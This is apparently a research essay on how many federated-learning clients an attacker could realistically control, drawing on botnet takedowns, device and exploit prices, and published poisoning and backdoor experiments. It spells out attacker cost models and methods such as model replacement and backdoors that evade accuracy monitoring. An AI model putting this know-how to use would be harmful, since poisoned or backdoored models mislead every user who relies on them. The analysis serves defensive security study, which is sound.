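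XLab used the busiest day's count as a lower limit on the number of devices, because it could see only part of the botnet and many boxes were off at any given time. This reasoning is sensible, but XLab could have counted a box twice if its address changed during the day.

The longer the period, the more a count of addresses overstates the number of devices. Santos's *The Symbiosis of Residential Proxy Services and Malware Ecosystems* reports 53 million addresses across 30 proxy services over 55 days in early 2026, but only 8.4 million on the busiest day. Counting addresses can also understate the number of devices, because several infected devices in one home usually share an address, as a Lumen researcher points out in CyberScoop's *Despite multiple takedowns, botnets continue to grow*.

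Published figures for IPIDEA's size differ by a factor of more than three. Santos observed up to 2.8 million exit nodes a day through some of its brands. IPIDEA advertised 6.1 million addresses, according to The Hacker News (2026). Lumen, a network company that can observe traffic across much of the internet, put IPIDEA at close to ten million addresses a day in July 2026, after its recovery. The lowest figure would make IPIDEA 0.09 percent of 3 billion devices, just below the ceiling for data poisoning.

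Claims about a network's size can be much further off. Dutch police attributed 17 million addresses to a proxy service called ASOCKS, while Lumen had seen an average of 100,000 to 200,000 victims. If each address or victim were a separate Android device, the police figure would be nearly 0.6 percent of all Android devices and Lumen's at most 0.007 percent. An estimate of M based on the police figure would be about 100 times too high.

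### Overlapping pools

The five recent networks in the table add up to about 24 million devices, or 0.8 percent, but many devices belong to more than one network. IntelFusions reports that Google found up to three proxy SDKs on a single XCPE box and that some boxes carried NetNut's software. Google also found NetNut components made for BADBOX 2.0. IPinfo's *Why 79 Million Proxy IPs Don't Disappear After a Takedown* reports that 46 percent of addresses across the proxy industry appear in several providers' pools.

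Operators also resell access to one another's devices. Lumen says a provider with a botnet of 500,000 devices can offer customers access to five million. If the provider buys only the ability to relay traffic through the other 4.5 million, it cannot change what those devices compute, so it can use only its own 500,000 for poisoning.

Videostrong's customers had more control because they could load their own software onto the boxes. Such an arrangement would let an attacker poison a model without first building a botnet. It also weakens the argument by Shejwalkar and colleagues that a botnet's owner could make more money from other uses. If one box can run several proxy services and commit advertising fraud at the same time, the botnet's owner can also sell access to a poisoner without giving up any of this income.

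Even all known botnets together fall well short of the fractions in the papers on untargeted attacks. Lumen's researchers told CyberScoop that the botnets they observe have nearly 60 million victim addresses in total. If each address were one Android device, that would be 2 percent of the 3 billion Android devices. To control 20 percent, an attacker would need 600 million devices, ten times that total and 60 times as many as BADBOX 2.0 had.

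### From a botnet to keyboard clients

TV boxes are not in the training population for a phone keyboard. BADBOX 2.0 would have needed about 3 million ordinary phones, or 30 percent of its devices, to make up 0.1 percent of 3 billion phones, and about 300,000, or 3 percent of its devices, to make up 0.01 percent. But Google describes the botnet's devices as uncertified, and uncertified devices should fail the attestation that Gboard requires. The botnet therefore probably contributed almost nothing to M for Gboard.

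IPIDEA included ordinary phones, but its software had less control over them. Google, quoted in Decipher's *Google Disrupts IPIDEA Residential Proxy Network* (2026), explains that the SDK turns the device into an exit node while the app containing it keeps working normally. Android isolates that app from the keyboard, so relaying traffic gives no access to the keyboard's training.

Relaying can lead to deeper control. Kimwolf's operators used proxy services to reach other devices in the same homes and took over those with no effective protection. KrebsOnSecurity describes the targets as mainly unofficial TV boxes and digital photo frames. An up-to-date phone doesn't normally accept commands from unknown devices on its home network, so the method's success on TV boxes is weak evidence that it would work on phones.

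In the recent cases, the operators with deep control of devices held mostly TV boxes, while those who reached millions of phones could mainly relay traffic through them. Poisoning a keyboard model requires deeper access to phones than that. HummingBad came closer to having it, but that was ten years ago, on phones running old software.

The original BADBOX, which researchers exposed in 2023, was a smaller case that involved at least 74,000 devices. Santos describes it as a backdoor in the system software of cheap streaming boxes, tablets and smartphones. Even if all 74,000 had been phones, they would have been only 0.0025 percent of 3 billion. The Triada rootkit described earlier suggests that deep infections of phones may be more common than these cases imply, though it may have had several operators.

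Proxy networks could be more useful to an attacker with fake clients. Thousands of emulated phones connecting from one data centre look suspicious, but proxies can make their traffic appear to come from thousands of homes, which looks normal. This would not help against Google's attestation, but an operator without strong attestation can't treat a wide spread of home IP addresses as evidence that its clients are genuine.

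The conclusion also changes for models that TV boxes train. Suppose a streaming app trained a recommendation model on 100 million certified Android TVs and all 1.3 million XCPE boxes took part. M would be 1.3 percent, which is 130 times the ceiling that Shejwalkar and colleagues propose, and system privileges would probably be enough for model poisoning. Their estimate seems much more reliable for phone keyboards than for cross-device learning in general.

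Botnets are also spread unevenly across countries. According to Claremont Graduate University, more than a third of the BADBOX 2.0 devices that researchers observed were in Brazil. If the same proportion applied to all 10 million infected devices, about 3.3 million would be in Brazil. That would be 2.2 percent of the country's active Android devices, assuming there are 150 million, and nearly seven times the worldwide figure. A phone botnet with the same distribution could be near the ceiling worldwide but far above it among the devices training a keyboard model for Brazil.

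### A hostile supplier

XCPE points to the strongest case against low ceilings, a phone manufacturer that does what Videostrong did. Like other pre-installed malware, the backdoor would have deep access on every phone from the start, and it might be part of the software that attestation treats as genuine.

Suppose a maker of cheap phones made 30 million of the 3 billion phones in use. If they qualify for training as often as other phones, M is 1 percent, or 100 times the ceiling for model poisoning. If 5 million of them are in a country with 50 million phones, M is 10 percent for a model trained only on that country's phones. That is within the range that papers on untargeted attacks assume, and the attacker would not need any fake clients to reach it.

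No documented case comes near these numbers for ordinary phones. Phone makers that sell tens of millions of devices also have more to lose than Videostrong did, since they would lose access to Google's apps on every future model if they were banned from certification. But XCPE shows that certification can fail on more than a million devices, so it would be unwise to rule out pre-installed malware on the attested phones in Gboard's population.

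A compromised SDK in an unrelated app can't interfere with the keyboard's training, however many phones it reaches, because it normally has only that app's permissions. In an app that trains its own model, the SDK could give the attacker control of nearly all of that model's clients, as could a release altered by an insider.

This concern is not just theoretical, given the 600 Android apps that contacted IPIDEA's servers, although there is no evidence that any of them used federated learning. Developers who are paid to include an unfamiliar SDK probably check it less carefully than a large company checks its keyboard app. The risk from SDKs is therefore greatest for small apps, where one bad choice of SDK could matter more than the number of hijacked phones worldwide.

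### Removal and takedowns

Play Protect gives Google a strong defence against harmful apps on ordinary phones because it can remove them remotely. After the action against IPIDEA, Play Protect began warning users about apps that contained the network's code and removing or blocking those apps. In the NetNut case, it disabled such apps automatically. Only certified devices can join Gboard's training, and these run Play Protect, so an attacker who relies on a known SDK could quickly lose most of these phones.

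A backdoor in the system software is harder to remove. The XCPE takedown cut the connection to Videostrong's servers but left the backdoor in place, and Arntz warns that other criminals could exploit it. To remove it, owners need clean system software from the manufacturer or a new box. Google has since tightened its checks on the software of certified Android TV devices, which should make another such backdoor less likely.

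Takedowns also tend to have temporary effects. Lumen found that the action against IPIDEA reduced the number of infected devices in its network by about 25 percent, but that the network was larger than before by early July 2026. According to Santos, Google had mainly disabled the websites through which IPIDEA sold access, while the operators kept control of many infected devices and sold their capacity through other services. A fall of only 25 percent is hard to reconcile with the report of nine million freed devices, unless many of those devices were rarely active.

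The rebuilt network may contain a larger share of TV boxes and a smaller share of phones than before, since Play Protect doesn't cover uncertified boxes. Santos links IPIDEA closely to malware such as BADBOX and Vo1d. CE Pro's *Growing Vo1d Botnet Targets Android TV Devices* (2025) reports that Vo1d had infected nearly 1.6 million Android TV devices by March 2025. None of the published counts separates phones from TV boxes.

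Both defences can be too slow. Kimwolf lasted about seven months after its move to TV boxes, and XCPE was active for roughly two years. The Japanese Gboard model took 38 days to train, so an attacker with a similar network of phones could take part in a whole training run before anyone dismantled the network.

Kimwolf's operators also made themselves easy to notice. According to XLab, they issued 1.7 billion attack commands in three days, and one of their control domains briefly ranked above Google's in a list of the world's most popular domains. Poisoning a model needs far less traffic. Once investigators find the network, Google can remove the app from the phones, but in the on-device system it can't subtract their past updates from the model, because the phones took part without a user identity. It would have to go back to a version of the model from before the attack, if it could work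 out when the attack began.

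## What it costs to control a given share

Buying enough phones to make up 0.01 percent of a billion clients would cost about $2.5 million, and 10 percent would cost about $2.8 billion. In a population of 1 million, 10 percent would cost $2.8 million. The cost depends on the number of devices, so the same budget buys a larger share of a smaller population.

### The cost model

An attacker can take over phones that already take part in training, or add phones of their own. Let p be the fraction of clients the attacker wants to control, N the number of clients before the attack, and c the price of one device. Some acquired devices won't run the app or qualify for its training, so let q be the share that are usable clients.

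Taking over existing clients leaves the population the same size. The attacker needs pN usable clients and has to acquire pN/q devices to get them:

cost of taking over clients = pNc / q

Phones that the attacker buys join the population and enlarge it. If x of them join N honest clients, the attacker's fraction is x / (N + x). Setting this equal to p and solving for x gives pN / (1 − p) phones:

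cost of buying phones = c × pN / (1 − p)

The second formula has no q because an attacker who buys a phone can install the app and keep the phone charged and on wi-fi. It holds only if every phone passes the operator's checks. To control 10 percent of a population that starts with 1,000 honest clients, the attacker has to take over 100 of them or buy 112 phones. The difference is negligible for shares below 1 percent.

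Shejwalkar and colleagues say a physical phone costs about $25, but they cite no source. They add that a model poisoner would also have to root each phone. The table shows what the phones alone would cost at that price.

| Compromised fraction | 1 million clients | 35.5 million (Gboard, Japanese) | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $2,500 | $89,000 | $2.5 million |
| 0.1% | $25,000 | $890,000 | $25 million |
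| 1% | $250,000 | $9 million | $250 million |
| 10% | $2.8 million | $99 million | $2.8 billion |
| 25% | $8.3 million | $300 million | $8.3 billion |

An attacker with $1 million could buy 40,000 phones. They would make up 3.8 percent of the smallest population in the table, 0.11 percent of the Japanese one and 0.004 percent of the largest.

These figures support the view that 25 percent is unrealistic for a very large app, since hardly anyone would spend $8.3 billion to make a keyboard's suggestions worse. They give much less support to a ceiling of 0.01 percent for model poisoning. Many companies could afford the $2.5 million needed to reach that share, and in the Japanese population the phones would cost less than one engineer's salary at a large technology firm. If 0.01 percent is the right ceiling for model poisoning, it must be because the training software is hard to take control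 of and keep under control.

A price of $25 is probably too low for a phone that meets Gboard's conditions for training. At $100 per phone, every cost in the table would be four times as high. Very large orders would also raise the price per phone. To control 10 percent of the total, an attacker would need to add 111 million phones to a population of a billion clients, and buying that many would push up the price of cheap models and attract attention.

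### Botnet devices at $1 each

Mozaffari and colleagues give the most detailed cost comparison in the poisoning literature. In their example of traffic cameras and wi-fi routers, an attacker buys access to devices in an existing botnet for $1 each. About 1 percent of these devices run the target application, so a usable client costs $100.

They apply these prices to simulated attacks on an image classifier. They divide the CIFAR-10 photographs among 1,000 clients, and the server selects 25 clients at random in each of 2,000 rounds. They run each test five times and report the median of the best accuracy reached in each run. CIFAR-10 has ten kinds of image, so 10 percent accuracy is no better than guessing.

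Three types of attacker each control 10 percent of all participants. The first uses only fake clients, which cost $1 each because any device will do. The second takes over 100 genuine clients and has to buy 10,000 devices to find them. The third is the hybrid described earlier, which takes over one to five genuine clients and uses images generated from their data to run more than 100 fake ones. To get five genuine clients, the hybrid attacker buys 500 devices, uses 106 of the other devices as fake clients and discards the rest.

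The table shows the model's accuracy in percent under four aggregation rules. For norm bounding, it shows results under the stricter of the two limits the researchers tested.

| Attacker | Cost | Median | Trimmed mean | Multi-Krum | Norm bounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.1 | 83.7 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| 112 fake | $112 | 49.0 | 43.9 | 82.1 | 52.5 |
| 1 compromised, 110 fake | $111 | 33.5 | 29.4 | 48.2 | 49.5 |
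| 3 compromised, 108 fake | $300 | 34.4 | 28.6 | 36.7 | 46.2 |
| 5 compromised, 106 fake | $500 | 33.5 | 27.9 | 35.7 | 44.8 |
| 100 compromised | $10,000 | 33.1 | 27.3 | 34.2 | 41.7 |

Under the median and the trimmed mean, a $111 hybrid attack did almost as much damage as one costing $10,000. Multi-Krum was more resistant and kept accuracy at 82.1 percent against purely fake clients, but a $300 hybrid attack came within three points of the most expensive attack. The saving was greater at 20 percent malicious clients, where a $250 hybrid attack reduced accuracy under Multi-Krum to 24.7 percent and a $20,000 attack with 200 compromised clients reduced it to 23.1 percent.

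The hybrid attack's low price depends on the image generator. When the researchers instead gave the fake clients copies of the five genuine clients' data, accuracy under Multi-Krum fell only to 76.9 percent. The low price also depends on fake clients being able to join. If attestation keeps them out, the only remaining attack in the table costs $10,000.

The operator's settings could matter more than the attacker's budget. Under norm bounding with the looser limit on update size, the model's accuracy was 83.7 percent without an attack and 10 percent under the $111 hybrid attack. With the stricter limit, accuracy was 41.7 percent under a $10,000 attack.

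The choice of data also made a large difference. In a second set of tests, the model learned to recognise characters handwritten by 3,400 people, each of whom was one client. Controlling 10 percent of them, or 340 clients, cost $34,000, but accuracy under the trimmed mean fell only from 87.5 to 78.7 percent. The attacker paid more than three times as much as in the CIFAR-10 test and did far less damage.

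Both prices in this comparison are assumptions. Mozaffari and colleagues say, without citing a source, that a botnet device can cost as little as $1, and they choose the 1 percent "for concreteness". They kept the same assumptions in a later version of the paper.

On those numbers, a usable client for a phone app would cost $100 through a botnet, four times the price of a $25 phone. The botnet becomes cheaper once q, the share of hijacked phones that are usable clients, exceeds 4 percent, which it probably does for a popular app. Gboard's billion installs are about a third of the 3 billion active Android devices. If a third of the phones with Gboard also qualified for training, q would be about 11 percent, and at $1 per hijacked phone a usable client would cost $9. An attacker who wanted 0.1 percent of the Japanese population would need 35,500 usable clients. Getting them through a botnet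 would take about 320,000 hijacked phones and cost $320,000, while buying 35,500 phones would cost $890,000.

The formula for taking over clients also fails when it requires more devices than exist. For large shares of large populations, a rich attacker would run out of hijacked phones long before running out of money. At q = 1 percent, controlling 10 percent of a billion clients would require 10 billion hijacked devices. Even at q = 11 percent, it would require about 900 million, roughly 90 times as many as in the largest known networks of hijacked Android devices.

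### What installs sell for

Published prices for getting software onto other people's devices are mostly below $1, but none is for the kind of control that model poisoning requires.

The oldest evidence comes from criminal pay-per-install services, which charge customers for putting malware on other people's PCs. For *Measuring Pay-per-Install*, Caballero, Grier and colleagues collected the malware that four such services distributed between August 2010 and February 2011. The paper reports prices of $100 to $180 per thousand PCs in the most popular countries, often the United States and Britain, and $7 to $8 per thousand in the cheapest regions, mostly in Asia. That is between 0.7 and 18 cents per device. Of the 20 most common malware families at the time, 12 used these services.

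A later study, *Investigating Commercial Pay-Per-Install and the Distribution of Unwanted Software*, by Thomas, Elices Crespo and colleagues, covers a more respectable version of the business, in which a free program comes bundled with other software and the user clicks to accept it all. The study tracked advertised prices for Windows PCs through 2015. An install cost about $1.50 in the United States, $0.80 in Britain, and between 2 and 10 cents in most places outside North America, Western Europe and Japan.

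Both markets let the buyer choose the country. This helps an attacker who wants to poison one language's model, because q would be much lower if the devices were spread around the world. Some populations are also cheaper to attack than others. At the 2015 prices, an American device cost at least 15 times as much as one in a cheap region.

Thomas and colleagues traced an average of 3.5 million downloads a week to four of these networks, a figure they regard as a lower limit. One of the largest companies in the business reported revenue of $460 million for 2014. An order for a few hundred thousand devices would not have been unusual in a market of that size.

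The closest equivalent for phones is paying people to install an Android app, which app developers usually do to make the app look popular. Farooqi, Feal and colleagues (2020) recorded 2,126 such offers in 2019 for *Understanding Incentivized Mobile App Installs on Google Play Store*. The average payment was 6 cents for installing and opening an app, and 52 cents if the user also had to do something in it, such as register or reach a certain level in a game. An ordinary advertisement costs $1.22 per install.

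These people use genuine phones, so attestation wouldn't exclude them. Paying them could be a cheap way to poison a small app's data. An attacker who wanted to control 0.1 percent of a population of 1 million could pay 1,000 people 52 cents each, or $520 in total, plus what the intermediaries keep.

Users gained through paid installs rarely stay. Farooqi and colleagues published a simple voice-recording app and ordered 500 installs from each of three platforms. They received 1,679, and two of the platforms delivered theirs within two hours. One day later, only seven users pressed the record button. At 6 cents per install, each user who was still active cost about $14, more than half the price of a $25 phone. Some of the others may have kept the app on their phones, but an unused app collects little data to train on.

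| Study | Period | What the buyer gets | Price per device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caballero and colleagues | 2010–2011 | Malware on a PC | $0.10–0.18 in the most popular countries, under $0.01 in the cheapest |
| Thomas and colleagues | 2015 | Bundled software on a Windows PC | $1.50 in the US, $0.80 in Britain, $0.02–0.10 in most other regions |
| Farooqi and colleagues | 2019 | A person who installs an Android app | $0.06, or $0.52 with a task |

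Compared with these prices, $1 per device looks reasonable and perhaps a little high. But an ordinary Android app can't interfere with the keyboard, so these install prices are best read as a lower limit on c for Gboard. They are more realistic for an app that trains its own model and has weak protection.

Proxy networks are a more recent market for access to phones. In IPIDEA's case, SecurityWeek describes payments to app developers, but these bought only the ability to relay traffic, so even a published rate would be weak evidence of the price of deeper control.

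### The price of an exploit

An attacker who wants deep access to strangers' phones may need an exploit, a method of using a software flaw to break in. Crowdfense, a broker that buys undisclosed exploits, offered up to $5 million in 2024 for a way to break into Android phones. Operation Zero, a Russian competitor, advertised up to $20 million for phone exploits in 2023. Brokers resell at a profit, so an attacker who bought from one would pay more than the broker did.

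The attacker pays this fixed cost once, however many phones they break into. If F is the price of the exploit, the cost of taking over clients becomes F + pNc/q. A $5 million exploit adds $50,000 per client for an attacker who needs 100 clients, $50 per client for 100,000 and 5 cents per client for 100 million.

An exploit therefore makes a small attack very expensive but could in principle make a huge one cheap. This is the best economic argument against a low ceiling on the compromised fraction, because the cost no longer rises in proportion to that fraction. In practice, an exploit loses its value once Google discovers and fixes the flaw, and discovery is far more likely if the attacker uses it on millions of phones than on a few selected ones. The attacker would also have to finish before the fix reached most phones, and Gboard's training favours phones with recent software.

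### Running costs

The purchase price is only the initial cost. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that the attacker must then avoid both anti-malware software and Android's checks for modified devices. A rooted phone that passes attestation one month may fail it the next, so some of the hardware can become useless during training.

Model poisoning also needs skilled staff. In the older Gboard design, the server sends each phone a training program that changes often. Shejwalkar and colleagues expect the attacker to need an engineering team to study each new version and adapt the malicious code to it. If the team had five people who each cost $200,000 a year, it would cost $1 million a year. That is less than half the price of the phones that make up 0.01 percent of a billion clients, but 400 times the price of the phones that make up 0.01 percent of a million.

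Data poisoning avoids most of this expense because the attacker leaves the training software unchanged. The difference between the two types of attack is therefore partly one of fixed costs, which are highest per phone for an attacker with few phones. A constant factor of ten between the ceilings doesn't reflect that.

The attacker also loses hijacked devices as owners remove the malware or replace their phones. If a share r of the devices is lost each week, replacing them for t weeks brings the total cost to 1 + rt times the original price. The Japanese Gboard model took 38 days to train, or about 5.4 weeks. At a loss of 10 percent a week, the $320,000 network in the earlier example would cost about $490,000 in total.

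Malware distributors also have to keep changing their files so that antivirus programs don't recognise them. Caballero and colleagues found that they did this every 11 days on average, and some did it twice a day. The researchers note that criminals could still afford to rebuild a PC botnet from scratch after a takedown, at a few cents per machine.

Rented networks can also lose many devices at once. A customer who moved from IPIDEA to NetNut after the January 2026 takedown would have lost devices again when Google acted against NetNut in July.

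An attacker who owns the phones doesn't risk losing them to a takedown. A phone that draws one watt on average uses about 9 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, which costs less than $2 at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. The greater problem is that a room full of phones is conspicuous. Farooqi and colleagues noticed what appeared to be a phone farm among their paid installs because 18 rooted phones shared one wi-fi network. Spreading thousands of phones across many homes would require paying people to look after them, and the wages could soon exceed the price of the hardware.

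### More profitable uses

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that someone with a botnet and a capable engineering team could put them to better use than poisoning a model, such as stealing passwords, defrauding banks or advertisers, or demanding ransoms. A researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, quoted in MIT Technology Review's *Most malware tied to pay per install market* (2011), thought botnets were potentially worth millions of dollars a year.

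The argument is convincing for an ordinary criminal acting alone, who would earn nothing by making a keyboard slightly less accurate and could put the same work into fraud. This lack of motive makes poisoning less likely, but it doesn't reduce the number of phones the criminal controls, and a worst-case estimate of M depends on that number.

The argument is also weaker because one device can serve several criminals at once, as the XCPE boxes did. Caballero and colleagues saw the same on PCs, where pay-per-install services installed several customers' malware on one machine without any visible attempt to reserve it for one of them. A botnet's owner who sold access to a poisoner would mainly lose some secrecy, since every additional program makes the victim more likely to notice something and clean the device. The market price presumably already includes compensation for that risk, because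 an owner who expected to lose more than the buyer offered would refuse to sell.

Shejwalkar and colleagues mention another alternative, changing the app's behaviour directly on the hijacked phones to imitate the effect of a poisoned model. This would be simpler, but it would affect only the phones the attacker controls. If those are 0.01 percent of a billion clients, it would reach 100,000 people, whereas a poisoned model goes to everyone who uses the app.

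Backdoor attacks weaken the argument further. A company might pay a criminal to make a keyboard recommend its brand, since those recommendations could be worth a great deal to it. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider only untargeted attacks, and it is much harder to see how a criminal would make money from those.

Even an untargeted attack could benefit a competitor, as they acknowledge in their paper. If a rival's model reached 80 percent accuracy when it could have reached 85, users might switch, and the rival might never find out that anything was wrong. The competitor would weigh the cost of the attack against the value of those users, not against what the phones could earn from bank fraud. At $2.5 million for the phones, attacking a large service could be worth the money. The law is a stronger deterrent than the cost. A company that rents a botnet commits a crime and depends on criminals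 to keep quiet about it. If it buys its own phones instead, there will be invoices, and some employees will know what the phones are for.

A state has less to fear from the courts and doesn't need to make a profit. It may not need to build its own network either. Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups* reports that more than 550 groups that Google tracks, including some from China, North Korea, Iran and Russia, used IPIDEA's devices during a single week in January 2026. Not all of these groups work for governments, and they used the devices only to hide where their traffic came from. But attackers of this kind evidently rent access through commercial networks routinely.

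States have other uses for the same resources, however. An intelligence agency that owns a $5 million exploit can use it to read the messages of a few hundred people for as long as nobody notices. If it used the exploit on 100,000 phones to degrade a keyboard model, it would risk losing that access. An attack that uses bought phones and false data carries almost no such risk. At $25 per phone, a state could buy enough phones to control 0.1 percent of a billion clients for $25 million.

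## What attacks achieve at small fractions

How much harm a small compromised fraction can do depends mostly on whether the server limits the size of each update. Without a limit, one compromised client can ruin the model, or replace it with a backdoored one, in the round when the server selects that client. With a limit, attacks on overall accuracy have achieved very little when 1 percent of clients or fewer are compromised, but researchers report backdoors that still work at 0.1 to 1 percent.

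### The chance of being selected

An attacker can affect a round only if the server selects at least one compromised client. Suppose the attacker holds a fraction p of the population and the server picks n clients at random. Each pick is an honest client with probability 1 − p. If the population is much larger than the cohort, the picks are almost independent, so all n are honest with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that the cohort contains an attacker is therefore

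1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Compromised fraction | Cohort of 50 | Cohort of 500 | Cohort of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 39% | 99.3% |
| 1% | 39% | 99.3% | Nearly 100% |
| 20% | 99.999% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

The chance that a round includes a compromised client depends mostly on the product of the compromised fraction p and the cohort size n, so a cohort of 5,000 at 0.01 percent is about as likely to include one as a cohort of 50 at 1 percent. At 0.01 percent, Gboard's usual cohort of 6,500 phones would include at least one in 48 percent of rounds.

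In simulations with 20 percent malicious clients and cohorts of 50, attackers are present in almost every round. At 0.01 percent, they appear in about one round in 200, which gives honest clients many rounds to undo any reversible damage.

If a fraction p of clients is compromised and the server samples n clients per round, the chance that at least one compromised client is selected over T rounds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿᵀ. With 50 clients per round and 500 rounds, this chance is 92 percent even when only 0.01 percent of clients are compromised. The outcome therefore depends on how much harm one or two updates can do.

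### Untargeted attacks

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested untargeted attacks at these fractions on three tasks. FEMNIST consists of handwritten letters and digits from 3,400 people, and the researchers split each person's data into ten parts to get 34,000 clients. They divided the CIFAR-10 photographs among 1,000 clients. The third task, Purchase, is to sort shopping records into 100 classes, and it has 5,000 clients.

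In the paper, a data poisoner puts wrong labels on training examples. A model poisoner trains the model to make more errors and, under plain averaging, multiplies its update by an enormous number. The table shows the accuracy in percent that the paper's introduction reports under plain averaging, with each type of attack at its supposed maximum fraction of compromised clients.

| Data set | Cohort | Rounds | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% | Model poisoning, 0.01% |
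|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 50 | 500 | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 1,000 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 25 | 500 | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

The FEMNIST figures are unreliable. In the introduction, data poisoning lowers accuracy by 2 points and model poisoning by 10. In the results section, the losses at the same fractions are about 5 points for data poisoning and about 2 for model poisoning. The accuracy without an attack also differs slightly, at 83.4 percent in one place and 82.3 in the other. The paper doesn't explain these differences, which change both the size of the harm and which type of attack looks worse.

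The data-poisoning tests favored the attacker by giving each compromised client 20,000 examples on FEMNIST and 50,000 on CIFAR-10, about 1,000 times as many as an average honest client had and ten times the paper's own practical limit. Within that limit, Shejwalkar and colleagues describe the losses as negligible even with 10 percent of clients compromised. But elsewhere they call the losses under plain averaging non-trivial and dependent on the data set.

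They also tested three robust rules: norm bounding, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean. Most results at 1 and 10 percent appear only as curves, but the text gives the general pattern:

| Compromised fraction | Plain averaging | The three robust rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01%, model poisoning | 2 to 10 points lost | At most 1 point lost |
| 0.1%, data poisoning | 0.1 to 5 points lost | At most 1 point lost |
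| 1%, both types | Model poisoning very effective on CIFAR-10, data poisoning negligible on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10 | Under 1 point lost in most settings |
| 10%, both types | Data poisoning negligible within the practical limit | Some attacks effective, with larger losses under the trimmed mean than under norm bounding on FEMNIST |

A small attacker might do more harm by poisoning slowly over a long time. To test this, Shejwalkar and colleagues trained for 5,000 rounds with 0.1 percent of clients sending poisoned updates, ten times the highest fraction they consider plausible. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected, and norm bounding lost less than 5 points.

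The robust rules still did well in most settings with 1 percent of clients compromised, which is 100 times the 0.01 percent ceiling for model poisoning. So any mistake in simulating 0.01 percent would hardly matter for them. The result for plain averaging is much less certain because it depends on simulating such tiny fractions correctly.

Attacks that get past strong defences have used a larger fraction of clients. Liu and colleagues tested with 5 and 10 percent of clients compromised, and report an accuracy drop of 8.98 percent under FLTrust, a defence that compares clients' updates with one the server computes from its own clean data.

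### A tenth of a client

When 0.01 percent of clients are compromised, the FEMNIST population contains 3.4 attackers, the Purchase population 0.5 and the CIFAR-10 population 0.1. Shejwalkar and colleagues don't say how they simulated the last two.

The experiments may have made each selected client malicious with a probability of 0.01 percent, regardless of population size. The CIFAR-10 test involves 25 × 1,000 = 25,000 selections, so a run would include 2.5 malicious updates on average. This method is sensible because only the selected clients train.

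Alternatively, they may have rounded up to one attacker. The CIFAR-10 test would then have been at 0.1 percent, and the server would have selected the attacker about 25 times. The reported accuracy makes this less likely, because the server would first select one client in 1,000 around round 40 on average, and the model probably couldn't have reached 82.9 percent accuracy that early. With the other method, the first malicious update arrives around round 400 on average.

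The result depends heavily on chance in either case. With 2.5 malicious updates expected, about 8 percent of runs would have none. On FEMNIST with exactly three attackers, 11 percent of runs would never select one. In other runs, an attacker would appear in the first few rounds. A reliable figure at 0.01 percent therefore has to be an average over many runs.

Chance could explain why the paper reports two different model-poisoning figures for FEMNIST. It is a weaker explanation for the two data-poisoning figures, because with 0.1 percent of clients compromised, a run would include about 25 malicious updates, and luck would partly average out.

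### The best round and the last round

Shejwalkar and colleagues measure an attack's impact by comparing the model's highest accuracy in any round with and without the attack. This measure misses damage late in training.

Suppose the FEMNIST model reaches 82 percent accuracy after 300 clean rounds, and the server then selects a model poisoner. The paper reports that under plain averaging a single selected attacker prevents all further learning, so the model would be useless from then on. The measured loss in accuracy would still be less than 2 points, because the model had once reached 82 percent.

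Such an outcome should be common in these tests. If a run involves 25,000 selections and 0.01 percent of them are malicious, at least one malicious client is selected in 92 percent of runs. The best accuracy can therefore be high even if the final model is ruined in most runs. It does not establish that plain averaging "converges with high accuracy" under model poisoning, although the claim is reasonable for data poisoning, where no single update can do so much harm.

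Earlier work held that one compromised client can stop plain averaging from converging. Shejwalkar and colleagues present their results as contradicting this, but both findings can be true because training goes well until the server selects the compromised client.

An operator could defend the measure when attackers appear once in 200 rounds, because if accuracy collapses in round 301, the operator can go back to the model from round 300 and pick a new cohort. With cohorts of 6,500, the operator would have to discard nearly half of all rounds with 0.01 percent of clients compromised. At 0.1 percent, only about one round in 670 would have no attackers.

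The paper attributes the robustness of plain averaging to client selection, because the server samples such a small part of the population that many rounds contain no attacker. But for a given fraction of compromised clients, the chance of selecting an attacker depends on the number of clients in the cohort, not on the cohort's share of the population. If 0.01 percent of clients are compromised, a cohort of 5,000 drawn from a billion phones includes an attacker in 39 percent of rounds. The paper tested cohorts of 25 to 50, but it assumes that production cohorts can reach 5,000 when it argues against slow aggregation rules.

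The evidence that plain averaging withstands model poisoning is therefore weak, and weakest for the large services the paper mainly covers. The paper's case for simple defences is much stronger. An operator who limits the size of updates doesn't need to rely on attackers being absent from most rounds.

### Backdoors from a few clients

A backdoor attack preserves the model's overall accuracy, so an operator who monitors only accuracy has no reason to revert to an earlier version. Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed in 2018 that such an attack can need only a few clients under plain averaging.

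In model replacement, the attacker trains a copy of the shared model to include the backdoor. The compromised client then sends the difference between this copy and the current shared model, scaled up to offset the averaging. Late in training, the honest updates are small and largely cancel out, so the new shared model is almost exactly the attacker's copy. In the original tests, a single attacker in a single round raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100 percent. The rate then fell gradually, but even a fairly weak backdoor lasted more than 20 rounds.

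Their word-prediction test is close to the keyboard case. It used posts by 83,293 Reddit users, each treated as one client, with 100 clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to complete a chosen sentence with a chosen word, such as "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is". When the attacker controlled eight users, or 0.01 percent of clients, the backdoor worked 50 percent of the time on average over 100 rounds.

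Random selection alone is unlikely to produce that result. Eight attackers among 83,293 clients would appear in about one round in 100, so in 38 percent of 100-round tests the server would select none of them. Even a perfect backdoor that never faded would average only about 36 percent success over the 100 rounds, because it would usually start late or not at all. The attackers in this test must have been lucky or had more chances than random selection would give them. In a run of 3,000 rounds, they would be selected about 29 times, so the attack would depend much less on luck.

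Data poisoning needed far more clients to match the effect of the eight model poisoners. The paper's introduction gives the number as 400 clients, or 0.5 percent, but the results section gives 2.5 percent, which would be about 2,100 clients. Both figures are well above the 0.1 percent ceiling.

In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) chose inputs that honest clients almost never have, so that ordinary training would not correct the backdoor. For example, they taught an image classifier to label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. They report that such backdoors work when 0.5 to 1 percent of clients are malicious.

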